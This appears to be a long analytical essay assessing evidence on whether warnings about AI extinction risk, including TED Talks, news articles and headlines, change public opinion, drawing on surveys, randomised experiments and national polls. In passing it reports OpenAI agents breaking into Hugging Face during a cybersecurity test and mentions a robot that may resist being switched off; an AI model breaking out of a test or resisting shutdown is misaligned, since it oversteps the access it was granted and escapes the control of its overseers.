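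Self-selection makes the starting estimates useless as a guide to public opinion, but its effect on the change in those estimates is harder to guess. People who come to a talk like this may be unusually willing to believe it, but they may also have heard most of it before. Only 16 of the 89 said they had heard little or nothing, and a TED Talk that YouTube recommends to millions of people probably reaches a higher proportion of newcomers.

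Another 40 people answered the first survey but not the second. If all 40 kept their original views, the average rise across everyone who took the first survey was 4.4 points instead of 6.4. To cancel the rise, those 40 people would have had to lower their estimates by an average of about 14 points, which seems unlikely. The missing answers could therefore have exaggerated the rise, but they probably don't account for all of it.

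The worst problem with the surveys as evidence about TED is that the talk took up only 13 of the 61 minutes. The conversation may have corrected the talk, in which case newcomers' views would have moved even further after the talk alone. Or Soares may have won people over by answering objections well, which a TED speaker usually has no chance to do. A third survey, straight after the talk, would have helped to separate the talk's effect from the conversation's.

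### When the other side answers

The Munk Debates, a Canadian series, give a rough idea of how audience opinion changes when opponents get equal time. In June 2023, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark argued that AI research poses an existential threat. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell argued that it doesn't. About two thirds of the audience agreed with Bengio and Tegmark before the debate. According to Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate*, the vote afterward swung three points against them, so LeCun and Mitchell won.

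But a side that starts with more supporters has more to lose. If one person in ten on each side had changed their mind, support would have fallen from 67 percent to just under 64 percent, even though both teams were equally persuasive. The voting system also failed at the end, as a commenter noted under *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk*, and some people may never have emailed a second vote. The safest reading is that the debate left the balance of opinion roughly where it was. At Harvard, where there was a questioner but no opponent, estimates rose.

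### Paid viewers and readers

In the Existential Risk Observatory's *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*, Alexia Georgiadis tested warnings on people who, unlike the conference audiences, had not chosen to hear about AI. The Observatory aims to raise public awareness of existential risks, so it had an interest in finding that warnings work.

The Observatory ran ten surveys of 50 people each, in the United States and the Netherlands, using Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The first round, in December 2022, included a CNN video about Stephen Hawking's fears, a video by the YouTuber PewDiePie and a 500-word article from Vox. Participants listed the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction in the next 100 years, then watched or read one item and made the list again. The Observatory counted a person's awareness as higher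 if they added AI to the list or moved it up. Between 26 and 64 percent of people did so, depending on the item, and the average was 40 percent.

Participants also estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction within a century. The average rose 6.8 points, from 13.5 to 20.3 percent. The rise at Harvard was almost the same, but it started from 50.5 percent. The Harvard question also included permanent disempowerment and told people to assume that nobody would hinder the companies, but the gap between the starting averages still gives some idea of how unusual the Harvard audience was.

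Prolific's participants aren't representative of the public. A reader of the Existential Risk Observatory's summary warned that Prolific's American users are quite liberal and educated, and that 74 percent of them had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

Another reader questioned how the Observatory counted responses. It treated every rise in a person's estimate of the probability of extinction as an effect of the video or article, and grouped falls with unchanged answers. This overstates the effect when people are partly guessing. Suppose 100 people watch a video that has no effect on them. Few of them have thought about the probability before, so when they answer again, 40 repeat their first number, 30 give a higher one and 30 give a lower one. The Observatory would count the 30 people who gave a higher number as people whose awareness the video had raised.

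Suppose the video persuades ten of the 100 people, and the other 90 vary as before. Then 37 people's answers will rise, including 27 who were guessing, and 27 people's answers will fall. Counting only the rises gives 37 percent, but subtracting the falls gives the correct answer, ten percent. The Observatory replied that it had also examined changes in the average, which takes the falls into account. The 6.8-point rise in the average is therefore better evidence than any count of people whose answers rose.

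Chance matters less for the lists of extinction events, because only about 7 percent of participants named AI the first time. If only chance had been at work, about 7 percent would have named it the second time too. Only people who named AI the second time could count as more aware, so chance can explain at most about 7 of the 40 percentage points.

Demand effects could explain much more. People who have just watched a video about AI causing human extinction, and are then asked to list possible causes of extinction, will think of AI first and can easily guess what the researchers are testing. After a video about supervolcanoes, they would presumably have listed volcanoes. Without a group that watched something else, the Observatory couldn't tell whether viewers had changed their beliefs or were just remembering the video.

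### CNN against Fox News

In April 2023 the Existential Risk Observatory tested seven more items on 350 Americans, again with 50 people for each. This time it also asked them how concerned they were about existential risk from AI, on a scale from 0 to 10.

| Item | Higher awareness | Change in estimated probability, in points | Change in concern (0–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Economist, on stopping AI from going rogue | 52% | about +8 | +1.5 |
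| CNN, Stuart Russell on pausing AI experiments | 48% | +9 | +1.5 |
| CNBC, Gary Marcus on a six-month pause | 48% | +9 | +1.3 |
| Time, Yudkowsky's call to shut AI down | 48% | +11 | +1.3 |
| Time, Barten and Yampolskiy on uncontrollable AI | not given | about +4 | +1.3 |
| Fox News article, on an AI pioneer's fears | about 30% | about +4 | +0.9 |
| Fox News video, on the White House's response | about 30% | about +8 | +0.7 |

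Three of these items feature people who have also spoken at TED: Russell, Yudkowsky and Marcus, a professor at New York University. Yudkowsky's article in Time, which appeared shortly before his 2023 talk and made much the same case, produced the largest rise in estimated probability. This result is about as close as the published evidence comes to measuring the effect of a TED Talk on AI. But his readers didn't hear him make the argument, or hear Chris Anderson or a TED audience react.

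The Existential Risk Observatory suggests that trusted outlets are more persuasive. More than 80 percent of participants had some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with 55 percent for the Fox article and 62 percent for the Fox video. Its seven items don't test this properly, because the outlets carried different messages. CNN showed a leading researcher arguing that experiments must stop, while the Fox video covered the White House's response, so Fox viewers may have been calmer because the news itself was less alarming. To isolate the outlet's effect, researchers would have to show people the same words under different logos.

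The groups were also small. The difference between 52 and 48 percent is two people out of 50. The difference between 48 and 30 percent is nine people, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 15. The Fox article and the item co-written by Otto Barten, the Observatory's director, were the least effective on estimated probability, so the Observatory's results on that measure did not favor its director's work.

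Means can mislead in the opposite way from the Harvard median. The medians for CNN and both Fox items rose relatively little, and the Observatory thinks a few people with very high answers may have pulled up the means. If one person in a group of 50 goes from 5 to 95 percent, the group's mean rises by nearly two percentage points.

The same surveys asked whether AI laboratories should pause the training of systems more capable than GPT-4 for at least six months. In the Existential Risk Observatory's *Unveiling the American Public Opinion on AI Moratorium*, the share who said yes rose from 24 to 39 percent on average, and support for a government ban if the laboratories refused rose from 22 to 35 percent. The Observatory stresses that a majority answered "yes" or "maybe", but "maybe" does not indicate clear support. Support for a voluntary pause was highest, at 54 percent, among participants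 who had watched CNN and CNBC coverage in which an expert argued for one.

Participants also became more likely to say they would vote in a referendum on a pause. The question measured only how likely they were to vote, so someone who planned to vote against a pause could also answer ten.

Asking people to report their own change of mind produces higher numbers. Noah Wilson gave 100 people one of four short texts about the dangers of AI and then asked how it had affected their concern. After about three minutes of reading, 79 percent said they had become more concerned. At Harvard, only 33 percent moved upwards after an hour. The two groups and the questions were very different, Wilson had no earlier answers to check against, and 20 of his readers were friends and family. He assigned the texts at random and found no statistically significant difference between their effects. Since everybody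 read a warning, he couldn't compare any of the texts with no warning at all.

### How long the change lasts

None of these studies measured whether the change lasted even a day. Kestin and Soares didn't follow up with their audience, and the Existential Risk Observatory acknowledges that it examined only short-term effects. Its first paper mentions earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted. If that applied to warnings about AI, the 6.8-point rise would shrink to about 3.4 points, but the Observatory didn't test this.

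The Existential Risk Observatory has since asked new groups of Americans what they think are the three most likely causes of human extinction. The share who name AI without prompting rose from 7 percent in December 2022 to 24 percent in December 2025 and 34 percent in the latest survey, in 2026. The Observatory acknowledges that some participants don't take the questions seriously and that some answers contradict each other, so it puts little weight on the 34 percent alone and more on the rise.

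That rise makes it hard to measure a lasting effect. A researcher who showed people a TED Talk last December and questioned them again this autumn might find that many more of them feared AI, but much of that increase would have happened without the talk because of the news.

### A sound test of a TED Talk

Random assignment would solve that problem, as Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich showed in a study of apocalyptic warnings about AI. To test a TED Talk, researchers could recruit a cross-section of adults without telling them the subject. Half would watch Russell's 2017 talk on safer AI and half Bill Gates's 2015 talk on epidemics. Everyone would then answer the same questions about several dangers, including AI and epidemics, and each group would serve as the comparison for the other. Researchers could also see whether both talks made people gloomier about everything.

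Random assignment would make the groups similar, so nobody would need to answer the questions before the talk. Without a first survey, participants would also have one less clue to what the researchers want. The researchers could reduce demand effects further by asking the questions a few days later in a separate survey that doesn't mention the talk, and they could ask again a month after that.

The questions should cover understanding as well as fear. One question could be whether Russell's robot would always let a person switch it off. The right answer is no, as Russell told Anderson. If a talk raised people's estimates of the risk by ten points but most of them got this question wrong, it would have alarmed them without explaining much.

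The groups would have to be much larger than 50 or 89. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 30 points, detecting a six-point difference four times out of five takes about 400 people in each group. If half the effect fades, detecting the remaining three points takes about 1,600 in each group, plus extra to allow for dropouts.

This wouldn't be very expensive. Wilson paid $125.71 for 80 of his readers. At the same price per minute, showing an 18-minute talk to 800 people would cost about $7,500, which is less than the cheapest ticket to TED's Vancouver conference. The larger version would cost about $30,000.

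## Randomised experiments on the message and the messenger

Grady Booch said at TED in 2016 that worrying about superintelligence was a dangerous distraction. If he was right, even an accurate talk about extinction could do harm by making the audience care less about the damage AI already does. Experimenters have tested whether this happens, which warnings work best, and whether it matters who gives them.

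### Who thinks extinction talk is a distraction

According to the distraction hypothesis, focusing on hypothetical future catastrophes diverts attention and money from the harm AI is causing now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) lists several people who hold this view. The philosopher David Thorstad thinks technology companies talk about extinction to look responsible, which relieves the pressure on them to fix their present products. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru sees the talk as a diversion by the same people who invest heavily in AI companies. In a 2023 editorial quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, the journal Nature told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI poses risks today.

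*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords also found fears for human existence exaggerated. The Lords couldn't rule out a catastrophe, but said these fears must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems such as cyber attacks and disinformation. The article criticises rich countries for trying to reduce future suffering "while remaining ignorant of actual suffering" in poorer ones.

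An academic interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* said that AGI is easy to talk about because Nick Bostrom and Max Tegmark tell wonderful stories about it in their books, but that this doesn't make it the greatest risk. The appeal of a good story matters especially in talks, because a speaker with 18 minutes has good reason to choose the subject with the best stories.

Some of these critics worry about what ordinary people think, and others about what companies and governments do. A survey experiment can test only the first concern.

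### Three experiments with headlines

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the hypothesis on 10,800 people recruited through Prolific. The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results.

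Participants in the main groups saw five headlines, each with a few lines of text. One group read about AI causing a catastrophe, another about present harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third about benefits. A control group saw no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' headlines would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

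Everyone then rated statements about catastrophes, present harms and benefits. In the first experiment, they rated how likely AI was to cause a problem or be capable of causing it. Hoes and Gilardi thought people might be confusing how likely a problem was with how serious it would be. They therefore added separate questions about how likely each outcome was in the next ten years and how large its impact would be if it happened.

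The table shows how much the catastrophe headlines changed the ratings.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
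| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of getting a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so even if the headlines had no effect, three or four would pass the usual 5 percent threshold by chance. The adjusted p-value accounts for the number of tests.

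The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe. The rise was 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7 percent of its range. Six of the last seven rows, which cover present harms, also show rises, though most of these could be chance. Those rows should show falls if the headlines had distracted people from present harms.

The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the second experiment, which narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. In the third experiment, the rating rose by 0.11 instead. Judging by the unadjusted p-value of 0.45, the margin of error for that result is roughly 0.29 either way, so it is still consistent with a fall of up to about 0.2 points. The two experiments also differed slightly, because participants rated one statement of each kind in the second and all of them in the third. Together, they provide good evidence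 against a large distraction effect but weaker evidence against a small one.

Participants thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than catastrophes, and more likely to cause them, regardless of what they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally. This is odd if they took the question literally, since human extinction would have a greater impact than biased software. Some may instead have given a general impression of how much each problem mattered.

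Hoes and Gilardi describe their results in terms of concern, but the three ratings they rely on measure what people think AI can or will do. Their title also makes a stronger claim than Hoes's summary for the University of Zurich, in which she said discussion of long-term risks was "not automatically" coming at the expense of attention to present ones. Five headlines can't reproduce the effect of years of news coverage, but they are fairly close to what people get when they hear about a talk second-hand.

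Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) got similar results in a smaller study, *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* They questioned 97 Americans before and after having them read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks from AI. After reading, participants were more negative about AI's effect on society and had less faith in safety testing. Their answers about AI replacing doctors, teachers and other people hardly changed, so the articles didn't make them take that prospect less seriously. This part of the study compared readers only with their own earlier answers, so it has the same weaknesses as the Harvard survey.

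Hou and colleagues were mainly interested in language that treats AI as a person, which TED speakers use whenever they say what a machine wants. They gave another 718 people one of two versions of neutral articles about chatbots or recommendation systems. Participants read either that nobody fully understands how AI models "think" or that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". With the results for both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no difference between the versions on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. But the articles weren't warnings, and the wording could matter more in a talk about machines that resist being switched off.

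### Newsrooms, funders and parliaments

People can become more worried about one AI risk without worrying less about another, but a committee has limited time for hearings. Suppose a parliamentary committee holds ten hearings a year on AI and divides them between biased software and extinction in proportion to how worried its members are about each. They rate their worry about bias at 8 out of 10 and about extinction at 4, so bias gets about seven hearings. Then they all watch a frightening talk, and their rating for extinction rises to 7. They are still just as worried about bias, but it now gets only about five hearings.

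The committee could also respond to the talk by holding 13 hearings instead of ten, in which case bias would again get about seven. So whether extinction talk takes attention away from other subjects depends on whether it increases the total attention AI gets, which Hoes and Gilardi didn't set out to measure. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats their result as evidence that individuals aren't distracted, but says it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

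Critics have kept making the argument since the experiments came out. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, journalists wrote headlines warning that the machines had gone rogue. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former OpenAI safety engineer, called this the wrong story and a distraction from the real problem, according to PBS's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test?* (2026). Asking readers how much they worry about bias can't test her objection, which was to how journalists explained one event.

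On the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000, Alex Hanna was disappointed that US senator Bernie Sanders had hosted a panel on "the existential threat of AI", with Tegmark among the speakers. But in the clip that she and her co-host Emily Bender played, Sanders complained that the richest and most powerful people in the world were building "a runaway train with no brakes". His warning about extinction also attacked the power of technology companies, whereas Gebru and Thorstad say that talk of extinction protects that power.

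TED also has a limited number of speaking slots. Even if an audience can worry about many problems at once, a curator who gives a slot to Bengio can't give it to Luccioni.

### Jobs and children against extinction

Others do fear extinction but object to talking about it because they think it doesn't get the public to act. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans in October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Jobs did best, children came next, and existential risk did worst.

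The researchers used maximum difference scaling. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the 18 messages, chosen at random, and picked the most and least compelling. Each person therefore saw each message three or four times, on average, alongside different messages. In its simplest form, a message's score is the percentage of its appearances in which people pick it as best minus the percentage in which they pick it as worst, so a message picked equally often as best and worst scores zero. If a message appears 100 times and people pick it as best 40 times and as worst 15 times, it scores 25.

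This is a good way to rank messages because people can't rate them all highly, but the scores are only relative. If all 18 messages would have persuaded people to sign a petition, the least popular would still have a negative score, and if none would have, the most popular would still have a positive one. Random selection made the comparison between messages fair, but without a group of people who had seen no message, the test can't show that any of them changed anyone's mind or behaviour.

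Each theme was also represented by only three messages. Mental health did badly largely because of one message about an AI therapist that made someone doubt what was real. The other two averaged zero. Better writers might have written more effective messages about existential risk, though Trippenbach and colleagues found that theme mattered more than style.

In their abstract, they claim that existential risk was the lowest-performing theme "across all demographics", and Centre for Future Generations' *From catastrophic to concrete* repeats the claim. In their results, however, existential risk came last or second to last in most groups, but fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, especially with Trump voters and the oldest people, so Americans responded better to messages about some kinds of catastrophe than others.

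Job loss was the most compelling of the 18 messages, but it may not lead people to protest. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about losing their jobs but rarely connected this with politics. They often thought it was up to them to retrain.

Other evidence does suggest that reading about a present harm can make people want drastic policies. In an experiment reported in *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), people who had read about deceptive uses of AI in elections were more likely than others to support a complete stop to AI development, a more sweeping policy than even Yudkowsky proposed at TED. Support was already high among people who hadn't read about these uses, at 39 percent of Republicans and 28 percent of Democrats.

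### Why extinction might put people off

Trippenbach and colleagues offer three psychological reasons why messages about existential risk did poorly. One is that people avoid thinking about their own death. According to terror management theory, a reminder of death makes people defend the beliefs they already hold, so they may dismiss a message like "if anyone builds it, everyone dies". But the messages about children did well, and people in the focus groups kept mentioning teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. If thoughts of death put people off, those deaths should have done so too, unless people only avoid thinking about their own.

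Another reason is that people underestimate exponential growth. Bengio said at TED that the length of task AI could complete was doubling every seven months. If that continued for five years, an AI that can now complete a one-hour task would be able to complete a task of about 380 hours. Someone who assumed it gained an hour every seven months would expect less than ten hours. This could well make a forecast like Bengio's feel unrealistic. It explains less about reactions to the message that AI could kill everyone, which people can understand without projecting a trend.

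The last reason is that people remember and respond to things they can connect to their own lives. Most adults have had a job, and many have a child. Nobody has lived through a takeover by machines, but people have seen it in films, which may make the idea easier to picture and harder to take seriously. The researchers consider a counterexample, *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war that affected public opinion. They argue that its viewers had seen pictures of Hiroshima and that many had lived through the bombing of cities in the Second World War.

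This third explanation fits the ranking best, but it was easy to make it fit once the ranking was known. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they are applying findings from other fields and have no direct experimental evidence for AI. The strong version of their argument, that most people will actively dismiss warnings of extinction, is also hard to reconcile with Hoes and Gilardi's results, because participants' views moved slightly towards the catastrophe headlines.

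The researchers work for organisations that can use the result: the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Their stated aim is to mobilise the public to demand rules for AI. They believe that AI poses an existential risk, and they hope that anger about jobs and chatbots will lead to safety tests, independent audits and liability laws, which could then be used against catastrophic risks too. Critics like Gebru fear that talk of extinction will draw attention away from present harms, but this plan depends on keeping attention on them. The researchers admit that it could get no further than parental controls for chatbots.

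### Scientists, journalists and executives

In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (2025), Brodeur, Cook and Valenta tested whether the messenger matters when the message stays the same. They randomly assigned 2,142 Americans, chosen to be representative of the population, to five groups. One group read nothing, and the other four each read a short text, from either a scientist or a news outlet, that praised AI for saving energy or criticised it for using so much.

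People then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 to 100. The content of the text affected their ratings far more than its source, which made little difference. The group that read nothing averaged 8.5. The positive text raised the rating by 20.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 20.7 when it came from the news. The negative text lowered it by 28.4 points when it came from a scientist and by 30.4 when it came from the news.

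The messenger made a statistically significant difference to only one of the many outcomes. People who read the positive text were keener on a fridge with AI in it if the text came from a scientist. That could easily be luck, since ten independent comparisons would produce at least one such result about 40 percent of the time even if the messenger had no effect. The experiment could also have missed smaller messenger effects. The gap for the fridge was 9 points, and anything much below 8.5 would not have been significant. The positive text changed people's preference by only about 12 points, whoever delivered it, so on this question at least, a messenger effect half the size of the message's effect would have gone undetected.

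The two messengers were also rather alike. Brodeur and colleagues compared scientists reporting their findings with journalists reporting scientists' findings, so readers had a scientist's authority behind the text either way, and neither messenger was a famous person on a stage. The messenger could matter more for the claim that AI may end humanity, because listeners have little except the speaker to judge it by, whereas engineers can measure electricity use.

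The texts about energy use also made people more pessimistic about AI's effect on humanity in general, by 10.5 points. This result bears on the distraction hypothesis, because concern about electricity bills and emissions evidently didn't use up people's capacity to worry about AI and seems instead to have spread to their view of the whole technology.

Nobody appears to have published a randomised experiment that attributes the same warning about AI to a researcher, an executive and a celebrity. Some studies vary the speaker but also vary the words. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), AI experts read a randomly chosen passage by Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner or a journalist at WIRED. The passages differed, so a stronger reaction to Russell's could be due to his argument or his name. The same problem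 applies to the Existential Risk Observatory's video of Elon Musk and its video about Stephen Hawking.

The closest recent evidence on executives comes from focus groups. For Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reactions to a script. In July the script argued that people should take catastrophic risks seriously because Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned about them. Liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives didn't. In August the researchers replaced the three men's warnings with the story of the Hugging Face break-in, which most participants hadn't heard about, and the script became much more persuasive.

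The researchers also changed other parts of the script, so the results don't establish that events persuade people better than executives do. They called AI dehumanising instead of claiming that it makes people dumber, and admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction. The groups were neither large nor randomly assigned. Executives are also unusual messengers, because their warnings can sound like confessions or advertisements. Axios' *AI CEOs are scaring America* (2026) points out that calling AI dangerous reinforces the idea that only a few companies can build it safely, which helps them raise money.

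Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025), in *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, found that Americans think less well of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, mainly because they believe AI science is having unintended consequences. It is unclear how this affects the credibility of AI scientists' warnings. Someone who thinks AI scientists are reckless may distrust everything they say, or may believe them when they admit to being worried.

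Agreement among scientists may matter more than the standing of any one scientist. In two experiments reported in *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026), telling people about a scientific consensus increased their support for beneficial uses of AI. But a speaker who wants to warn about extinction can't honestly claim a consensus. In the test by Trippenbach and colleagues, concrete risks to jobs and children also worked better than appeals to what other people think.

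An experimenter could compare researchers with executives as messengers without inventing any quotations, because some of each signed the one-sentence CAIS statement. One group would read the statement with the name of a scientist who signed it, another would read the same statement with the name of a company chief executive who signed it, and a third would read it with no name.

A messenger can also make a difference by bringing a larger audience, even if they are no more persuasive. The videos on the YouTube channel of ControlAI, a group that campaigns against superintelligence, got just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). One video it paid another YouTuber to make got 1.6 million. Experiments miss this advantage because they pay all participants to give the message their attention.

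### Believing a warning and acting on it

Hoes and Gilardi found that warnings of catastrophe have some effect, while Trippenbach and colleagues found that they do worse than any other message tested. These findings can both be right because the studies measured different things. Suppose a woman reads that AI could wipe out humanity and raises her estimate of the risk from 5 to 10 percent. She is then asked whether that message or one about her daughter's chatbot would be more likely to make her write to her representative, and she picks the one about the chatbot. Her responses would count as a success for the extinction message in the first study and a failure in the second.

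The two studies' findings are also consistent on her priorities. Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought present harms more likely than catastrophes before anyone tried to persuade them. If forced to choose, many would presumably also have put jobs ahead of extinction.

In the first round of focus groups, Engagious found that people supported all six of the regulations it described, including safety tests and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Someone could therefore support the policies a speaker wants even if the talk fails to convince them that AI might end the world.

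Asking people what they would do is a poor substitute for measuring what they do. Trippenbach and colleagues asked which messages would make people act, and Brodeur and colleagues asked which appliances they would prefer. Hoes and Gilardi included signing a petition among their outcomes, but did not use it in their test of distraction. In a randomised trial of a TED Talk, researchers could measure action directly if they waited a week, gave every participant a link for writing to their representative, and counted the letters.

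## Polls, searches and viewing figures

If a warning about AI can change people's answers within minutes, warnings that reach enough people should eventually change national polls. American pollsters have repeated a few questions about AI since 2022 or 2023, so researchers can compare the results with the dates of talks, open letters and product launches. Opinion shifted sharply in 2023, but too much happened that year to attribute the shift to a particular warning.

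### General concern about AI

Pew Research Center (2026), an American research organisation, asks people whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. In December 2022, 38 percent were more concerned than excited. The figure had risen to 52 percent by the start of August 2023 and has stayed between 50 and 52 percent in the three surveys since, the last in June 2026.

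Between the December and August surveys, OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking for a pause in training more powerful systems, Yudkowsky spoke at TED, and the Center for AI Safety published the CAIS statement. Many people also tried ChatGPT for the first time. Any one of these, or several together, could have caused the jump.

The flat years that followed are a little more informative. Bengio gave his TED Talk, Soares and Yudkowsky published their book, and the documentary *The AI Doc* came out, but the figure was the same in June 2026 as in August 2023. But the question doesn't capture every change in worry. Someone who was already more concerned than excited about AI and then became terrified of superintelligence would give the same answer as before.

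A talk could also persuade millions of people without polls detecting it. Pew's 2026 survey had a margin of error of 1.8 points, so two surveys of that size have to differ by about 2.5 points before the change can be distinguished from chance. The United States has about 270 million adults, so 2.5 points is nearly 7 million people. A talk that changed the answers of one viewer in ten would need almost 70 million adult American viewers to produce such a change, more than twice the number of subscribers TED's main YouTube channel has worldwide.

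Gallup and Bentley University ask Americans whether AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts of both. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), the share who answered "more harm" fell from 40 percent in 2023 to 31 percent in 2025, then rose to 39 percent in 2026. Pew's figure hardly moved over the same years, so the two polls conflict on whether Americans grew calmer after 2023.

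In Gallup's latest poll, the share who thought AI did more harm than good rose most among adults under 30, from 36 to 47 percent in a year. The share of that group who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 62 to 75 percent. Worry about work probably explains the rise in perceived harm better than talks about extinction do. Pew also found that 71 percent of Americans in June 2026 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, up from 64 percent in August 2024.

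### Concern about extinction

YouGov, another polling company, has asked Americans several times how concerned they are that AI will cause the end of the human race. It first asked 20,810 adults (*How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023) and later asked much smaller samples. The table combines those who were "very" and "somewhat" concerned. The figure for late 2024 is from MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI*, and the two for 2025 are from YouGov (2025).

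| Survey | Very or somewhat concerned | Events shortly before, or since the previous survey |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | GPT-4, the pause letter, Yudkowsky's article in Time |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | TED2023, the CAIS statement, the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 36% | News coverage of a teenager's suicide after using a chatbot |
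| March 2025 | 37% | Bengio and colleagues' paper on Scientist AI |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 43% | TED2025, Bengio's talk put online |

Concern was slightly lower after the CAIS statement than before it, and lower still a year later. This doesn't show that the statement reassured people. The April 2023 survey came soon after the pause letter and may have caught a brief peak. The extinction question was also the last of three in that survey, as YouGov explained, and earlier questions can influence later answers. But anyone who claims that the warnings of spring 2023 produced a lasting rise in fear of extinction has to explain the decline.

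The rise from 37 to 43 percent in 2025 is better evidence that TED had an effect, because Bengio's talk went online in May. But with about 1,100 people in each survey, a difference of nearly six points could be due to chance. The share of people who told YouGov that AI's effects on society would be negative had also risen before Bengio spoke, from 34 percent in December 2024 to 40 percent in March 2025. It was 41 percent in April and 47 percent in June. Whatever was making Americans more pessimistic about AI before the talk may have continued afterward. The rise then stopped, and the figure was 46 percent in YouGov (2026), a survey from early April of that year.

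Since then, Americans have divided along political lines. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42 percent in 2023 to 61 percent by September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45 to 44 percent. The argument Bostrom and Harris made at TED gives both groups the same reason to worry, so talks like theirs could have caused the change only if conservatives didn't watch them or didn't believe the speakers. Politicians are a likelier cause, since by September Bernie Sanders had proposed a ban on superintelligence and Donald Trump had rejected the idea.

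The word "concerned" also makes this question hard to interpret. Someone who thinks the chance of extinction is one in a million could answer "very concerned", because extinction would be terrible, or "not at all concerned", because it is so unlikely.

More concern doesn't necessarily mean more knowledge either. MarketingProfs reported that in the late 2024 survey, 49 percent of people who claimed to know a great deal about AI were concerned about extinction, compared with 36 percent of all respondents. But academic experts seem more positive than the public about AI in general. *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public Challenge Socially Accepted AI* (Brauner, Glawe and colleagues, 2025) compared the views of 119 academic AI experts and 1,110 members of the public on 71 possible developments in AI, and found that the experts saw less risk and more benefit. A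 worried researcher on a stage may therefore move public opinion further from the average expert's view.

The only evidence here about the earliest TED Talks on AI comes from Britain. YouGov's *There has been a 10pt increase* (2023) reports a sudden rise in the share of people who consider AI one of the main threats to humanity's survival, after six years of tracking the question. Bostrom, Harris and Russell had all given their talks by 2017. If the talks had any effect on British opinion in those six years, it was apparently too gradual or too small to be noticed. ChatGPT and the news coverage of 2023 changed the answers within months.

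### Different questions, different answers

Pollsters have asked about extinction more often in 2026, but in different words, and the results vary. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reported a poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted for the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June. In that poll, 27 percent thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI. In a poll for ABC News and the Washington Post, 33 percent saw a "high risk" of extinction, according to The Pulse of NH's October article *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*.

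Softer wording produces much larger numbers. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) reported that when Politico's pollsters gave people a scale of risk in mid-September, 17 percent thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 percent saw a significant risk and 26 percent a moderate one, for a total of 63 percent. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that 73 percent were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival".

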